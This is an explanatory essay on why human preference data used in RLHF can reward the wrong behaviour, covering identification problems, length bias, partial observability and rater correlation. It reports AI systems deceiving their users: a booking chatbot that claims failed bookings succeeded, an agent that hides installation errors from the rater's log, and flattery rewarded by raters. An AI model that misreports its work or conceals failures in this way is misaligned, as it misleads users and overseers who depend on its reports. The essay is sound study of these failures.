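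OpenAI has begun to examine some groups of users directly. In the GPT-5 system card, it said emotional dependency was very important but hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare. Two months later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a separate set of test conversations for emotional reliance, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. Separate tests deal with the problem of small numbers for groups that somebody has already identified.

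Another approach is to check a random sample of answers for harm, regardless of who received them. If a model never used to encourage theft or drinking and now does so in 30 per cent of conversations with 2 per cent of users, 1,000 randomly chosen answers should contain about six cases, a noticeable rise from zero. OpenAI estimates rare failures in a similar way for GPT-5.5. It takes real conversations with the previous model, removes identifying details, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and labels the results automatically. It estimated that 0.056 per cent of replies, or about one in 1,800, might break its harassment policy, but warns that such estimates can be considerably biased. The method would also miss harm that builds up over several turns, because the new model writes only the final reply.

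Counting harmful answers requires a judge that can detect them. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which could usually spot replies that encouraged violence or endorsed extreme politics. It did much worse when the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the error, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then told the judge that users couldn't see the tool's output and that hiding an error was deception, and used it to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead began talking people out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

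## What preference data cannot reveal in any quantity

The users of the booking chatbot couldn't see that its tool had failed, so they rated the story it told them. Raters can only respond to how good an answer seems to them. That apparent quality combines the answer's true quality with any error the rater makes in judging it:

apparent quality = true quality + error

Votes depend only on the sum. Suppose a user asks whether to take a certain tablet with food, and answer A says yes while answer B says no. Each answer is worded the same in World 1, where the tablet needs food, as in World 2, where it doesn't.

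| World | Answer | True quality | Error | Apparent quality | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: plainly right | 2 | 0 | 2 | 73% |
| 1 | B: wrong, and only slightly convincing | 0 | +1 | 1 | 27% |
| 2 | A: wrong but convincing | 0 | +2 | 2 | 73% |
| 2 | B: right but unconvincing | 2 | −1 | 1 | 27% |

Apparent quality differs by one point in both worlds, so under the Bradley-Terry model A wins 73 per cent of the votes in both. Another million votes would make that figure more precise without making either world more likely. Reading the answers wouldn't help, because the words are the same in both worlds. But training on these votes improves the policy in World 1 and makes it worse in World 2. World 2 is plausible, since the raters studied by Wen and colleagues accepted more wrong answers from the model after it was trained. To find out which world they are in, the developers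 would have to ask a pharmacist or read the leaflet.

Statisticians call this an identification problem, because even unlimited data of this kind fit more than one state of the world. Asking raters how sure they are doesn't solve it. *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) gives a proof that McCoy developed with Drazen Prelec and Sebastian Seung. The proof compares two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In the model, two-thirds of people vote yes on each question, with yes voters 67 per cent sure and no voters 83 per cent sure. The votes and confidence levels therefore can't show which answer is correct, even though everyone in the model reasons perfectly from what they know.

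One remedy is to also ask each person to predict how others will vote. People who know that the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg often also know that most others will say Philadelphia. In the model, 67 per cent of people vote yes on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and the same share vote yes on whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. On average, they predict about 81 per cent yes votes for Philadelphia and 42 per cent for Columbia. "No" for Philadelphia and "yes" for Columbia therefore get more votes than predicted, and both are correct. According to MIT News, choosing answers this way led to 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting, on subjects that included general knowledge and medical diagnosis.

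Asking people to predict others' answers might even settle the Reno question without an atlas, because people who know that Reno is further west probably expect others to get it wrong. But this method needs a minority who know the answer, and ordinary preference data don't include such predictions.

### Why length counts as a bias

The same problem affects length, though less obviously. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how to infer what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into choices and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. A voter who always picks the longer answer might

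- want long answers and choose perfectly,
- want short answers and reliably choose the opposite, or
- want nothing in particular and pick the longer answer out of habit.

All three descriptions predict the same votes, so the votes can't rule out even the absurd-sounding one, that voters want short answers and always choose long ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because descriptions like these are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. Most people would find it more reasonable to say that voters want accurate, useful answers but take length as a sign of effort when they are in a hurry. That account is more complicated.

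Christiano makes a similar point about a table of what a person would do in every possible situation. The table wouldn't show which choices were mistakes, and a system that predicted the person perfectly would reproduce the mistakes. To do better than the person, the system needs a model of human error, which he calls "the main affair".

Researchers can call length a bias only because they have already judged that length isn't quality. Anyone who trusts the careful raters in Bharadwaj's experiment over hurried Arena voters is making the same kind of judgement, since nothing in the votes shows whose choices are better. Arena made a different judgement when it argued that style is part of a chatbot's job.

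To detect an approval exploit from votes, an analyst needs a measurable feature, variation in that feature across the answers raters compare, and a reason to think the feature is worthless. Padding meets all three conditions fairly well. Convincing false claims share no measurable feature, which is one reason automated searches miss them.

Preference data can reveal the effect of a feature only if the feature varies between the answers being compared. In the style-control regression, each column holds a difference between two answers. If every answer opens with a compliment, the column for compliments contains only zeros, and the votes carry no information about them. This could happen late in training, when developers take both answers from a policy that already has the habit. They could still find the habit by comparing the policy with an older version, if they thought to look.

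Features also have to vary separately. If confident answers are always long, no number of votes will show whether raters like the confidence or the length. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) stresses the need for overlap, meaning that the underlying features must occur in different combinations. It recommends that researchers control those features deliberately instead of collecting whatever comparisons arise.

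It may be obvious why a feature is worthless, or it may take expertise to tell. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Anyone can see that three spaces between words don't improve an answer about politics. It is harder to say whether emotional validation helped someone, and judging advice about a pill takes medical knowledge.

### Raters who see only part of the work

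When a model searches the web or runs software, its answer may leave out information the rater needs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF does in this situation. In the paper's setup, the policy's actions produce a sequence of events, but the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and compares two attempts by their expected value under that belief. The rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with this expected value in place of the score.

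If the same events always produce the same log, then with unlimited comparisons standard RLHF favours the policy whose work looks best to the rater. Lang and colleagues compare that policy with the one that is truly best and define two ways it can fail:

- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate its work by more on average, and it looks better than the best policy.
- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate its work by less on average, but the work is worse than the best policy's.

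They prove that if a policy looks best but isn't, and the best policy doesn't look as good, then the first policy must show at least one of these failures.

In one example, an AI agent can install software, and a rater reads the log. The agent can discard error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace. A rater who finds no mention of the software can't tell whether the installation failed or the agent never tried.

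Suppose, with invented values, that a successful installation is worth 4 points, no attempt 0, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −6 because the user won't know to fix it. Installation works half the time. On average, installing openly is then worth 0 and installing with errors hidden is worth −1. But suppose the rater thinks there is only a 25 per cent chance that a silent log hides a failure. The rater then values a silent log at −1.5, so hiding errors appears to be worth

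(4 − 1.5) / 2 = 1.25

and training favours it. Installing openly would look better only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds. When Lang and colleagues simulated their own version, the policy switched between hiding and showing errors exactly where their theory predicted.

Overjustification may explain some long answers. If raters are too suspicious of a silent log, the policy learns to print a detailed one that they would rather not read. The detailed log gives them an accurate view of the work, but that isn't worth the extra reading.

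Developers can't always correct for what raters can't see, even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of how raters form their beliefs. In the installation example, a success looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent was discarding errors. The comparisons therefore determine only an average value for the two kinds of success, so a reward that strongly favours discarding errors could fit every choice. But in the example with the detailed log, the comparisons are enough to recover what the rater values.

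Lang and colleagues tried such a correction on four small simulated cases. It found the best policy in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. Standard training found it in none. The simulated raters were far more orderly than real ones, and the correction used their exact beliefs, which no developer would know.

### Agreement between raters

Checking how often raters agree can catch careless raters, but it can't catch a mistake that most careful raters make. If 90 per cent of raters give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, two randomly chosen raters agree 82 per cent of the time, whether that answer is right or wrong.

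Asking the same rater twice has the same weakness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend such tests for finding raters who answer without having a real opinion. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. But they also point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass a consistency test while judging something other than what the developers intended. A rater with a firm false belief would pass too, so removing inconsistent raters could increase the share of votes that reflect the false belief.

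*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) distinguishes the effect of a systematic error from the effect of correlation between raters. Suppose raters make a share f of their judgements under conditions that change the probability of choosing an answer by δ. The overall probability then changes by f × δ. If f is 20 per cent and δ is 15 percentage points, an even contest becomes 53 to 47. More votes don't reduce this shift, even if the raters judge independently.

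Correlation doesn't change the size of the shift in this model, but it makes the estimate less precise than it looks. If raters work in groups of n and their judgements within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is the actual number divided by

1 + (n − 1)ρ

If raters come in groups of 200 and votes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters casting one vote each provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The standard error of an even split is then about 7 percentage points instead of 1.6. An analyst who treated the votes as independent could mistake the shared preferences of a few offices for a general human preference.

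Testing the reward model on new votes from the same raters won't expose the shift, because a model that has learned their error will predict those votes well.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry that annotators under prolonged stress may favour replies that offer unconditional emotional validation. They present this as a hypothesis, with illustrative numbers and no direct evidence, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on stress, and a common misconception about geography would shift the votes in the same way.

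### A guarantee and its assumptions

Under some conditions, however, the genuine reasons for a preference can be separated from the spurious ones. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) treat each answer as the product of underlying factors, some genuine and some spurious, and prove that the information in the genuine factors can be recovered in two situations.

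In one case, the developer can measure something that tracks the spurious factors, such as length, and this measure varies enough to reveal everything that depends on them. Someone still has to identify the bias. In the proof, a factor also counts as genuine only if it is statistically independent of the measure, so if thorough answers tend to be longer, the method may discard thoroughness along with the padding.

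In the other, nobody has to name a bias, because the method uses differences between raters. The proof assumes that

- each rater's score is a weighted sum of the factors that rater responds to, plus random noise,
- the distribution of a rater's scores is enough to determine its underlying parameters,
- the answers vary enough across all the factors, and the raters' weights differ enough, to separate the factors,
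- every rater responds to every genuine factor, and
- no spurious factor influences every rater.

The genuine factors are then exactly the ones that all raters share. The last assumption still holds when only a few users have a weakness, but it fails when a mistake convinces everyone. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor all raters consider would be "indistinguishable from a true causal one". Such a mistake would probably also break the assumption that every rater responds to every genuine factor, because raters who can't tell whether a claim is true can't respond to its truth.

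Their experiments tested only the method that needs a measure of the bias. In one, they added "Yes, you are right." to some answers, mostly correct ones in the training data, and made the link between the phrase and correctness weaker in the test data. At worst, their reward model chose correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for an ordinary one. This is encouraging for flattery in a fixed phrase, but a simple text search could also have found that phrase.

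Recruiting more varied raters would make the last assumption more plausible, but it wouldn't necessarily recover the truth. Suppose three raters judge the Reno question and all favour Los Angeles because it sounds right. The method keeps "sounds right" as a genuine factor. If one of them is replaced by somebody from Reno who judges by the facts, the raters no longer share that factor, so the method discards it. But it also discards the truth of the reply, because only one rater in three responds to it, and the reward would then favour neither city.
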